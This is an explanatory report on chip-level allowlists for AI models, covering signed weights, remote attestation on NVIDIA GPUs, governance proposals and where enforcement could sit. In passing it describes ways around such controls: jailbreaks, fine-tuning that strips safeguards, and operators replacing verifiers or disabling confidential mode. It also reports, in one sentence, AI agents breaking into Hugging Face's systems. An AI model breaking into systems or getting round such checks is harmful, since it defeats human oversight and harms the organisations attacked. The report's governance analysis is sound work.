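# Restricting AI chips to approved models: signed weights, remote attestation and their limits

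## Background: model weights, AI chips and cryptographic checks

One proposal in AI governance is to restrict AI chips to approved models. Accelerators, the processors that do the matrix arithmetic of large AI systems, would run a model only if an authority had approved it beforehand. The authority would mark its approval with a cryptographic signature, and the approved models together would form a model allowlist. No accelerator in commercial use is known to enforce a general allowlist of this kind. Manufacturers already ship many of the components for other reasons, such as keeping tampered firmware off a chip or hiding a customer's data from the company that runs the data center.

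In the simplest version of the check, a chip receives a model file, computes a short fingerprint of the file called a hash, and runs the model only if it finds a signature from the authority that matches the hash. How much this achieves depends on what a model file contains and on which parts of the machine carry out the check.

### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, made of many layers of simple units that pass numbers to the next layer. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. A layer takes a list of numbers *x* and returns *f*(*Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of weights, *b* is a short list of other learned numbers and *f* is a fixed function. The learned numbers in *W* and *b* are called parameters. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the Claude developer Anthropic,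 puts the largest models of its time at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

A weights file is a very long table of numbers and does nothing by itself. Separate code supplies the architecture, which is the order and layout of the operations that use those numbers. Using the same table with different code would give different results, usually useless ones.

Inference is the use of a finished model. The input passes through the layers once to produce an output, and a language model repeats this for each fragment of text it produces. Inference reads the weights without changing them. During training, software runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, works out how each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. *International AI Safety Report 2026*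 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this first and largest stage of training, called pre-training, as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

The two activities differ enormously in scale, but both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. The same data-center GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common type of accelerator) can do both.

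Inference also needs the weights in unencrypted form. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference. So the weights have to be decrypted inside the machine that uses them, where a chip could in principle hash them.

### Fine-tuning, adapters and quantization

Few people train a large model from nothing. They take an existing one and alter it, and there are several ways to do so.

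Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. A hospital might train a general model further on radiological images, or a university might adapt one to a language with little text online. This produces a new weights file, typically with the same size and layout as the old one but with many of its numbers slightly changed. Model developers also use fine-tuning to turn a pre-trained model into a helpful assistant and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

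An adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software adds at run time, has a similar effect without changing the original file. In the most popular design, the layer uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*, where *B* is a tall, thin table and *A* is a short, wide one. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of width 8 holds 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Anyone can distribute the adapter as a separate small file or merge it with the original weights to make a new full-sized file.

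Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes nearly every stored value, but the model usually behaves much as before, with some loss of quality that grows as the number of bits falls. The memory savings let small machines run large models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points to free tools that run quantized models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can see them.

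In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, so that the student learns the teacher's abilities without copying any of its weights.

A fine-tuned or quantized model reaches the chip in the example as a file with a new hash, but an adapter can change a model's behaviour without changing the approved file or its hash. There are many such derivatives. Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosted more than two million by 2025, according to Gomes, and its users increasingly upload altered models and adapters.

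### Why open release is irreversible

Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. (Open-source is a stricter term, since it usually implies that the training code and data are also published, under a permissive licence.) Publishing the weights lets researchers study the model directly, people with little money build on work they could never have afforded, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines.

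Releasing a model's weights also cannot be undone, because the developer cannot reach copies that people have already downloaded. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but a determined person can still get it from anyone who kept or re-uploaded a copy. Flaws are hard to fix for the same reason. A company that serves a model from its own computers can fix a flaw for everyone at once, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a new version and hope that people switch.

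Safeguards trained into the model do not make up for this, because further training can remove them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* reports, in a key update published in November 2025, that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse even protections designed to resist tampering. One explanation is that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has, as Jain and colleagues found in earlier work quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A model that learns to refuse in this way still has the dangerous knowledge.

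The more promising remedy is to filter that knowledge out of the data before pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering can be ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. Other attempts to build safety deeper into a model are less developed, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of the largest models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation, on the ground that prevention alone will not be enough once weights are public.

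Gomes cites experiments from 2024 in which fine-tuning a closed model through the company's own paid service also weakened its safeguards. The company still holds the weights, though, and can monitor or withdraw the service. If someone stole the weights, the company would lose that control, and the public would be in much the same position as after an open release. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft.

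### The parts of an accelerator system

A copied file still needs a machine to run on. An accelerator sits in a host computer, an ordinary server with its own central processor (CPU), memory, disks and operating system. The model file starts out on the host, where a program called the driver passes data and commands to the accelerator over a connection between the two.

An accelerator contains many arithmetic units and, close beside them, its own fast memory. An NVIDIA H100, a widely used data-center GPU, has 80 gigabytes of this memory. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so holding it requires at least 25 H100s, and no single chip ever holds the whole file.

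The arithmetic units execute kernels, small programs that each do one job, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. (These are different from the kernel of an operating system.) A single pass through a model runs a long sequence of kernels. Programmers can also write their own, and the chip will run them whether they are for AI, weather forecasting or fluid dynamics.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts and manages the accelerator. It runs on small control processors inside the chip, separate from the main arithmetic units. NVIDIA has published little about these processors, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the design of those on the H100 from patents, the open parts of the driver and their own experiments. They found that much of the firmware comes bundled with the driver, and that at start-up the host sends it to the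 chip, which verifies NVIDIA's signature before running it.

In normal operation, the host reads the model file, often converts the numbers to another format, divides them among several chips and copies them over piece by piece, so an accelerator never receives the file itself. The host then sends kernels to work on the numbers. The accelerator has only blocks of memory and programs that use them, and nothing marks one block as a model and another as a weather map. To hash models, a chip would need an added arrangement for receiving them whole or in agreed pieces.

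### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, returns 256 bits. The same file gives the same hash every time, and even a tiny change to the file gives a very different hash. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values, roughly 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given first one. If two people's hashes match, they can be confident that their files are identical without sending either file.

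A digital signature can show that an authority approved a file, which a hash can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer has two linked keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key and the file's hash *h* to compute a signature *s*. Anyone with the public key can then test *h* and *s*, and the test succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and *h* has not changed. According to the *Digital Signatures* page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a signature gives assurance that the claimed signer signed the information and that no one has modified it since. A signature on a model therefore shows that the authority accepted it, but is not evidence that the model is good.

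So the chip in the example needs to store little more than the authority's public key. It computes *h* from the weights it receives and uses the key to check the signature supplied with them. The key need not be secret, but it must be protected from replacement, because a chip with a different key would accept the wrong authority's approvals.

An allowlist lets only the listed items run, while a blocklist lets everything run except the listed items. The difference is large when copies are easy to alter, because an altered model has a new hash that is on neither list. An allowlist of hashes therefore blocks the altered model, and a blocklist lets it run. Office computers have used allowlists for years. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, NIST, 2015), which uses the older term "whitelisting", describes them as a way to stop malware and unlicensed software.

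### Secure boot, attestation and confidential computing

If an operator can replace the firmware that checks signatures with firmware that always reports success, the signatures are worthless. Another program can check the firmware, but that program needs checking too, so the chain must end at something trusted without a check, called the root of trust. One definition in NIST's *roots of trust* glossary entry is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In a chip, the root of trust is usually a small piece of code that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, together with a key built into the silicon.

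In secure boot, the fixed code verifies the signature on the first piece of firmware and starts it only if the signature is valid. That firmware does the same for the next piece, and so on until the device is running. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists secure boot among the mechanisms the H100 relies on. These signatures come from the manufacturer and cover the chip's firmware, so they do not restrict which model a customer then loads.

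Measurement is a milder procedure in which the device hashes each component and records the result, without necessarily blocking anything. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference document for internet engineers by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a typical arrangement in which code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program measures the operating system before starting it. Each layer must be unable to alter the record that the layer beneath made of it, because otherwise a corrupted program could hide its corruption.

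Remote attestation makes measurements useful to outsiders. The device signs its measurements with a key that traces back to the root of trust and sends them to a verifier. The verifier checks the signature, compares the hashes with a list of expected values, and sends the result to the party that must make a decision based on it, which Birkholz and colleagues call the "relying party". The verifier also needs proof that the report is fresh, because the device may have changed since it produced an earlier one. To get this proof, the verifier commonly sends a random number that the device must include in what it signs.

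The document describes a manufacturer that sells devices with an encrypted AI model inside and does not want customers to copy it. Each device sends an attestation report to the manufacturer's server, which releases the decryption key only if the report is in order, so that the model can't be decrypted on the wrong machine. An allowlist would use the same mechanism to control which models a chip runs, by adding the model's hash to the measurements that the verifier checks. The reports that NVIDIA's chips produce today contain hashes of items such as firmware and configuration.

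Attestation is also one of the two parts of confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is working on it. The hardware creates a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose memory even the machine's operating system and administrators cannot access. It then attests to what is running inside, so a remote customer can check it before sending secret data. According to *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, secure hardware began in consumer devices such as phones, where it protected biometric data, and later matured enough on server processors to handle AI work.

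NVIDIA brought the technique to its GPUs with the H100 generation. It relies on a matching feature in the host's CPU to join the two sealed areas, and the user's data travels between them encrypted. On the H100, Gu and colleagues found that the driver and one of the chip's control processors encrypt the contents of the commands and replies they exchange, but leave most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable to the host. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the next generation, in which encryption extends to the links between GPUs and covers the weights as well as users' prompts and the model's answers.

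Gu and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's confidential mode is designed to protect against a hostile operator who controls the host and may tamper with the connection to the GPU. They note that it does not cover an attacker who opens the chip package to probe it, or prevent the operator from switching the machine off. Confidential mode also does not restrict which models a GPU can run, and it keeps the user's model hidden from the operator.

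## What has been proposed and the case for it

A chip-level model allowlist is a rule, built into an accelerator or into secure hardware attached to it, about which AI models the accelerator will run. The chip blocks a workload if it classifies the workload as an AI model and the identity it computes for that model is not on the current list of approved identities. It runs all other workloads.

Under this rule, weather simulations and approved chatbots can still run, but chatbots missing from the list cannot. The rule does not limit what people ask an approved model. It also lets through any model that the chip does not detect as one. A designer could close that gap by making the chip block every unsigned program, as a games console does, but then scientists could not run their own code.

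### How an allowlist differs from other chip controls

Several other controls use much of the same hardware, and policy papers often discuss them together. Each checks something different, so loading an unapproved open-weight model has a different result under each.

| Control | Question the chip's check settles | Does an unapproved open-weight model still run? |
|---|---|---|
| Model allowlist | Is this model on the approved list? | No, if the chip recognises it |
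| Location verification | Is the chip where its owner claims? | Yes |
| Cap on computation | How many operations has the chip performed? | Yes, up to the cap |
| Operating licence | Does the chip hold a valid permission to work? | Yes, while the licence lasts |
| Remote off-switch | Has an authority told the chip to stop? | Yes, until the authority uses the switch |
| Encryption of secret weights | May this chip decrypt these weights? | Yes, because public weights need no decryption |

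Location verification mainly serves export controls. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe it as a way for owners to show that they have not passed their chips on to barred buyers. In one version, the chip answers cryptographic messages from servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is close by. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this version as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate of less than $1 million to set up and maintain such a system for several years.

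A cap on computation depends on a meter that counts the chip's arithmetic operations. The H100 already has such counters, but Ansari points out that their designers meant them for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they are a weak basis for enforcement against an unwilling owner. Caps are suited to controlling training, which takes an enormous number of operations. Running a trained model takes far fewer, and a harmless model uses the same number as a dangerous one of the same design.

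An operating licence lets a chip work only while it holds a signed permission that has not expired. A remote off-switch lets an authority stop a chip it had not previously objected to. The designs Ansari surveys largely combine the two, because the chip slows down or stops if the authority does not renew its licence. One design from the research organisation RAND would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance. A chip with a valid licence could still run any model.

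Encrypting a developer's weights, like using an allowlist, involves a check that links a model with a chip, but encryption restricts which chips can run a secret model, while an allowlist restricts which models a chip can run. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a long list of research questions, includes the encryption problem of how to ensure that code and weights run only with a licence that the chip has verified. The Future of Life Institute's *Hardware Backed Compute Governance* describes a demonstration, built with the start-up Mithril Security, for a developer that leases a confidential model to a customer it does not trust. Gomes gives the example of DistilLock, a system that keeps a company's teacher model inside protected hardware on the user's own device while the user trains a student model from it. In all these cases the developer wants the protection and can withhold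 the key, but once the weights are published there is no key to withhold.

### The proposals so far

*One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* (porby, 2023), posted on the online forum LessWrong in June 2023 by a pseudonymous user, suggested building on the driver licensing that NVIDIA already used to steer data-center customers towards its more expensive products. Only signed drivers would run, and data-center chips would disable themselves unless they received a periodic signal from a regulator, which would stop sending it if an owner refused an audit or could not document where the chips had come from. The chips would not check models at all. Inspectors would find out what the owner was doing with the chips by visiting and by collecting paperwork on the size, training data and expected capabilities of its models.

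Three months later, *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) went much further, proposing hardware that would run only "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a mathematical proof that it meets certain formal rules. A proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find, so a GPU could check it before running the program. People would agree on the rules and any program with a valid proof would run, so no authority would have to judge each program, as it would with an allowlist. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this would also prevent the misuse of open-source AI, because a published model would be bound by the rules of whatever hardware it needed.

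Tegmark and Omohundro expect, though, that the programs with proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings they think are too messy to verify formally. Instead, AI systems would discover useful algorithms and rewrite them as code that comes with proofs. They say it took people "gargantuan effort" to formally prove the properties of seL4, the core of an operating system. A GPU built to their design would therefore block practically all of today's models, including the ones an allowlist would approve.

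OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (May 2024) called for GPUs that can prove they are genuine and that keep weights encrypted until they are loaded. Each GPU would have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt its weights for particular GPUs. These measures protect a developer's weights from theft, and OpenAI did not propose that anyone else should decide which models a GPU may run. However, an allowlist would need much the same hardware, and OpenAI described confidential computing on GPUs as "nascent", with its success "far from given".

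The proposal closest to an allowlist comes from a 2026 forum post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?* Its author worries that open-weight models reach users without any monitoring and are not far behind the closed models that people can already use for large cyberattacks. Under the proposal, a GPU would load a model's tensors (the tables of numbers that hold its weights) only if the model came with a certificate showing that it complies with some safety standard. The author compares this to the certificates that websites obtain from recognised authorities to assure visitors that their connection is secure.

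The comparison works better for the signatures than for what they certify. A web certificate confirms that an encryption key belongs to whoever controls a particular web address, which a computer can test automatically. No comparable test exists for the safety of a model.

One suggestion is to spare hobbyists and researchers by applying the rule only to dangerously powerful models, such as those at or above ASL-3, a level in Anthropic's safety policy that calls for stricter safeguards. But then the chip, or someone else, would have to work out how powerful an unfamiliar model is before deciding whether it needs a certificate, which is much harder than comparing a hash with a list.

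The author would put the check in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. Much of CUDA runs on the host computer, which the operator controls, so a check there would be weaker than one inside the chip. In a reply under the post, the author reports building a detailed proof of concept. It uses SEV-SNP, a confidential computing feature of AMD's server CPUs, because CUDA is closed source. The prototype therefore shows at most that a CPU's trusted execution environment can carry out such a check.

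Researchers have mostly worked on related controls. O'Gara and colleagues, drawing on an August 2024 workshop, cover verifiable reports about training and inference, checks on which chips are connected to each other, location verification and offline licensing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a proposed secure companion chip that might verify a model's architecture and enforce licences, among other things. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) comes closer to an allowlist by suggesting, as future work, licences that "permit computation only for specific model weights or approved workloads".

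Ansari reviewed the hardware proposals published between 2022 and 2026 and consolidated them into 20 mechanisms, none of which is a model allowlist. The closest is a cloud company's refusal to deploy an unlicensed model. The company makes that decision, not the chip, and a customer can avoid it by switching providers or buying machines. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists 20 ways of governing deployed models and identifies hardware counterparts for twelve of them in Ansari's taxonomy. One is attestation of inference inside a trusted execution environment, which could provide evidence about a model but would not by itself block anything.

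*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026) explicitly mentions an allowlist, but for a narrower purpose than general safety. The allowlist would help enforce an international agreement prohibiting certain AI research, with chips refusing to run models capable of doing that research. A blocklist or a limit on model size could serve instead. The paper notes that AI hardware and software are mostly proprietary, which makes it hard to get chips to attest to a model's identity, and that the rule would reach only monitored chips. The closest precedent it finds is digital rights management, the copy protection on films and games, which has a poor track record.

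Even some of the strictest proposals do not include an allowlist. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a draft treaty to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Under *Article VII*, an international agency could limit the bandwidth between chips, the speed of their arithmetic and memory, and the numerical precision of their calculations. The limits on bandwidth and speed are meant to separate permitted inference from prohibited training, and the limits on precision are meant to separate AI from other work. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the agency could check this by rerunning the work at its own facility. The article does not mention a list of approved models, but the agency could add that requirement because the article's list of possible restrictions is open-ended.

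### The case in five premises

The argument for an allowlist depends on five claims:

1. Nobody can recall a model's weights after an open release.
2. Running a dangerous model takes scarce chips that only a few companies make.
3. A chip can recognise models and tell which one it is about to run.
4. Approval tracks safety, so that the models on the list are much safer than those left off it.
5. Governments can get the rule onto most of the chips that matter and keep it there.

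If all five hold, people who obtained a published or stolen copy of a dangerous model, or a copy with its safeguards removed, would have no suitable hardware to run it on. An authority could also withdraw its approval if a model turned out to be dangerous after release, which would come close to the recall that open release otherwise makes impossible.

Few people dispute that released weights cannot be recalled. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that closed models are also vulnerable. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (general ways of getting past a model's safeguards) in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, though both companies can still patch their models. People disagree about whether open release is harmful on balance. Hugging Face used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when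 OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. An allowlist could preserve that benefit, but only if the authority approved such models quickly enough for defenders to use them.

There is good evidence that the chips needed for training are scarce. According to O'Gara and colleagues, high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, and developers of the most advanced models typically train them on more than 100,000 H100s. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, cites an estimate from a policy proposal called Plan A that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take about 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world.

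But people who download an open-weight model don't have to train it, so they need only the hardware to run it. For a model with a trillion weights, that is only about 25 H100s, or fewer after quantization. Ansari cites research which found that even models well below the thresholds in current governance proposals can be dangerous, and that tightening the thresholds to catch them would disrupt a lot of legitimate academic and business work. The premise is therefore strongest for very large models and weakens as smaller ones improve.

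Nobody has shown that a chip can reliably recognize models when its operator is trying to hide them. Ansari reports that classifiers have distinguished AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Those results came from cooperative data centers, and no one has systematically tested the method on operators who disguise their work. An allowlist also requires identifying the particular model, not just the kind of work under way.

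Wide enforcement would need chip makers' help, and opinions differ on whether they would give it. porby expected NVIDIA to accept even onerous rules if they kept competitors out of the market. The 2026 forum post expresses doubt that a company growing so fast on demand for its chips would limit what customers can run on them. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, another Astral Codex Ten post, provides some evidence for this doubt by listing NVIDIA among more than a hundred companies that signed an open letter supporting open-weight models. O'Gara and colleagues see a possible incentive for chip makers to help, because governments that could check how customers used the chips might not need such broad export controls, and the makers could then sell to more countries.

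Even if the makers cooperated, enforcement would take years. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Older chips would stay in use in the meantime, and importing countries might refuse hardware that a foreign authority could restrict.

### Can anyone certify a model as safe?

Even if the chips worked perfectly, how well an allowlist protected people would depend on how well the authority chose its models. The 2026 forum post acknowledges that nobody knows how to determine reliably whether a model is safe, and calls this a core open problem in AI safety.

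The author suggests certifying a model's integrity instead. If AI companies generally release models with decent safeguards, a chip could accept the original versions and refuse altered ones, including copies whose safeguards someone has trained away. Integrity is far easier to certify, because the developer's signature is enough. But this approach assumes that the original was safe, and it wouldn't stop jailbreaks, which work without changing the weights. It would also block harmless fine-tuned models, which is why the author suggests limiting the rule to the most powerful models.

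To approve a model on its merits, an authority would have to rely on evaluations, in which testers try to find out what the model can do and how it behaves. An evaluation can show that a model is able to help with a cyberattack. But if the testers don't get it to help, the model may lack the ability or they may not have tried the right approach. The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix what the tests missed after release, so the evaluators have to anticipate what everyone who downloads it might do.

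The same weights can also become more capable without further training. Ansari's examples are having a model reason step by step, generating many answers and keeping the best, and letting it look up documents, all of which can greatly change the risk it poses. *Beyond Training* likewise treats the deployed system as the model plus its tools and the software around it. A certificate for a weights file covers none of these additions, so a model that passed its tests with little computing time and no tools might be dangerous with more computing time and access to tools.

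An authority also cannot fully rely on information from developers, such as their own test results, because it has limited means of finding out if they have misled it. Ansari describes a four-level scale of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed for AI audits. The highest level includes short-notice inspections, checks on hardware and continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. Brundage and colleagues judge the highest levels "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

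Governments can still run an approval process under these conditions. According to the forum post, the White House evaluated Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in 2026 after public access was suspended, and Anthropic then restored access. But these models are closed, so Anthropic can keep monitoring them. The author notes that most of the best open-weight models come from China and do not go through this review.

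An authority could also certify only that a model is unable or unwilling to do prohibited research, rather than that it is safe. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes this standard for models on the list. Developers might filter the relevant material out of the training data, use "unlearning" to remove the skill afterwards, or train the model to refuse, and evaluators could then test the result. Fine-tuning normally removes trained refusals, so they would last longer if the allowlist really did block altered copies, but they would remain vulnerable to jailbreaks. The certificate would mean that the model had failed a defined set of dangerous tasks, and its value would depend on how hard the testers had tried to make the model succeed.

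*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raises the further possibility of requiring all inference to pass through access controls, safety filters and audit logging. An authority would then approve the safeguards around a model and would not need to predict everything the model might do. Operators could update the filters when people discovered new forms of misuse, as developers of closed models already do. Someone would still have to verify that every machine was using the filters.

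## How a chip could check and enforce which model it runs

NVIDIA already sells data-center GPUs that can do part of the verification an allowlist needs. They can prove to a remote party that they are genuine and run NVIDIA's firmware, and customers use this proof to decide whether to trust a machine with their secrets. For an allowlist, the proof would also have to identify the model, and something in the machine would have to refuse to run models that aren't on the list.

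### How an NVIDIA GPU proves what it is running

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, reconstructed the attestation process on the H100. A program acting as the verifier runs in the user's confidential virtual machine, a sealed area on the host's CPU that works like a separate computer. The process goes roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate that ties the key to that device. This certificate belongs to a chain of five, with NVIDIA's root certificate at the top.
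2. At start-up, secure boot ensures that the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration. It uses some of these measurements to derive a second key, the attestation key, and signs a certificate for it with the device key.
4. The verifier collects the certificates and replaces the root certificate it received with its own copy, in case a corrupted driver supplied a false one. It checks the signatures along the chain and queries an NVIDIA service to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates.
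5. The verifier sends a random number, and the GPU returns a fresh report signed with the attestation key. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one measured component.
6. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of expected values for the firmware and driver versions in the report, and compares them with the measurements. A mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state.

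If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a ready state and start work.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists everything the company's verification tools can confirm about a GPU, including the hardware model, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging facilities are off, and whether the certificates and measurements are valid. Nothing on the list concerns model weights or any other part of the user's workload, so a GPU would pass whether its owner was about to run an approved model or a stolen one.

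Attestation does not cover all of the driver. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver. The reply explains that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the driver directly. The CPU's own attestation has to do that. Intel describes the two attestations as separate jobs, with one service verifying the CPU's sealed area and NVIDIA's service verifying the GPU.

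Software in the CPU's sealed area could also identify the model by hashing its weights before sending them to the GPU, and the CPU's attestation report could be used to verify that software. The evidence about the model would then depend on an Intel or AMD processor as much as on the GPU. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on something similar to produce credible records of how a model was trained.

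### Attestation across many GPUs

A large model needs many GPUs, so the protected area has to include all of them and the connections between them. At first, NVIDIA's confidential mode allowed only one GPU per virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a later mode for Hopper, the H100's generation, that assigns eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to a single virtual machine. This mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs. NVIDIA has extended attestation to the switches in this mode. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, so a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would not fit, though a 4-bit version would.

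Blackwell also supports groups of up to eight GPUs, and it encrypts the links between them. The software for this came later than the chips. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, one respondent promises the feature for a coming release, and a user later confirms that it works on an eight-GPU system. For its newest generation, Rubin, NVIDIA advertises a rack in which 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs form one protected area. That would be large enough for a trillion-weight model, but the description is NVIDIA's own.

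The protection slows the model only slightly. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a test on Blackwell GPUs with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5%, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. The headline figure of 98% of normal performance is near the favourable end of that range. The test measured a model that was already running, so the figures exclude attestation at start-up and the hashing of weights that an allowlist would need.

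### Proving and refusing

Attestation gives a verifier information but doesn't itself stop a chip from running anything. To enforce a restriction, the verifier must withhold something the operator wants until the hardware passes. NVIDIA gives the example of a model's decryption key, which the owner sends only after both the CPU and GPU pass attestation. An operator who tampers with the firmware still has a working GPU but can't decrypt the model.

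Apple's Private Cloud Compute instead withholds users' data from servers that run unlisted software. The service handles AI requests that are too demanding for the user's own device, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* presents it as a way to keep them private even from Apple. Apple publishes the software of every production version for inspection and records it in a log that it can add to but cannot secretly rewrite. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), Apple promises that users' devices will send data only to servers that can attest to running publicly listed software. An administrator could install other software on a server, but the server would then receive no requests.

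In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centers, where it uses NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Google owns the machines, but Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware involved. Software attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors wherever a compromised component could leak users' data. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over a summer preview period.

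This is in effect an allowlist of server software, and only Apple decides what is on it. It works because Apple controls what the phones do, and the phones have the data that the servers need. It doesn't restrict the chips, so Google could use the same kind of GPU to run any other model for any other customer.

With an open-weight model, users have readable weights and write their own prompts, so an authority has no key or data to withhold. It could still withhold the chip's operating licence. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the manufacturer or a regulator could renew the licence only if auditors had received evidence that recent work followed the rules. Enforcement would be delayed, because an owner with a 30-day licence could run a forbidden model for up to 30 days before the chip stopped. The scheme also depends on the firmware stopping the chip when it has no valid licence.

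To block a forbidden model before it produces any output, the chip or a device attached to it must refuse to load the model. NVIDIA's driver offers a small precedent. It keeps a flag that records whether the machine has passed attestation. According to an NVIDIA operations guide, if someone later resets the flag to zero, the driver fails to load until the user resets the whole virtual machine.

That refusal protects the user, who wants the check to work. In confidential computing, the suspected attacker is whoever runs the data center, and the user's own program acts as the verifier. Under an allowlist, the user may be the one trying to run a forbidden model, and would skip the verifier or replace it with one that always reports success. The hardware might be the same, but the check would have to move somewhere the user cannot alter.

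### Where the refusal could go

The main candidates for checking and enforcing which model a chip runs are the driver on the host, the chip's signed firmware, a separate guarantee processor, and a dedicated circuit in the accelerator.

| Place | What it can see | Who can change it | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Commands and data that the host sends to the chip | The operator, unless CPU attestation covers the driver | Drivers already enforce other conditions, but not which model runs |
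| Signed firmware | Commands, and whatever memory the control processors can reach | The manufacturer | Signed firmware is standard, but a model check exists only as an idea |
| Guarantee processor | Data entering and leaving the accelerator | A group of parties named in advance | Design on paper |
| Dedicated circuit | Memory and signals inside the chip | Nobody after manufacture, except for any parts left updatable | No known product |

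A check in the driver would be the quickest to write but also the easiest to remove, since, as Petrie and Aarne note, operators can easily modify or replace software. Running the driver in a sealed area on the CPU would let a verifier detect a replacement, but confidential mode is optional, and Gu and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the host can change its settings. An operator could therefore turn the mode off to avoid the check. To prevent this, the GPU would have to refuse to work with a driver that had not passed attestation, which would put the decisive check in the firmware.

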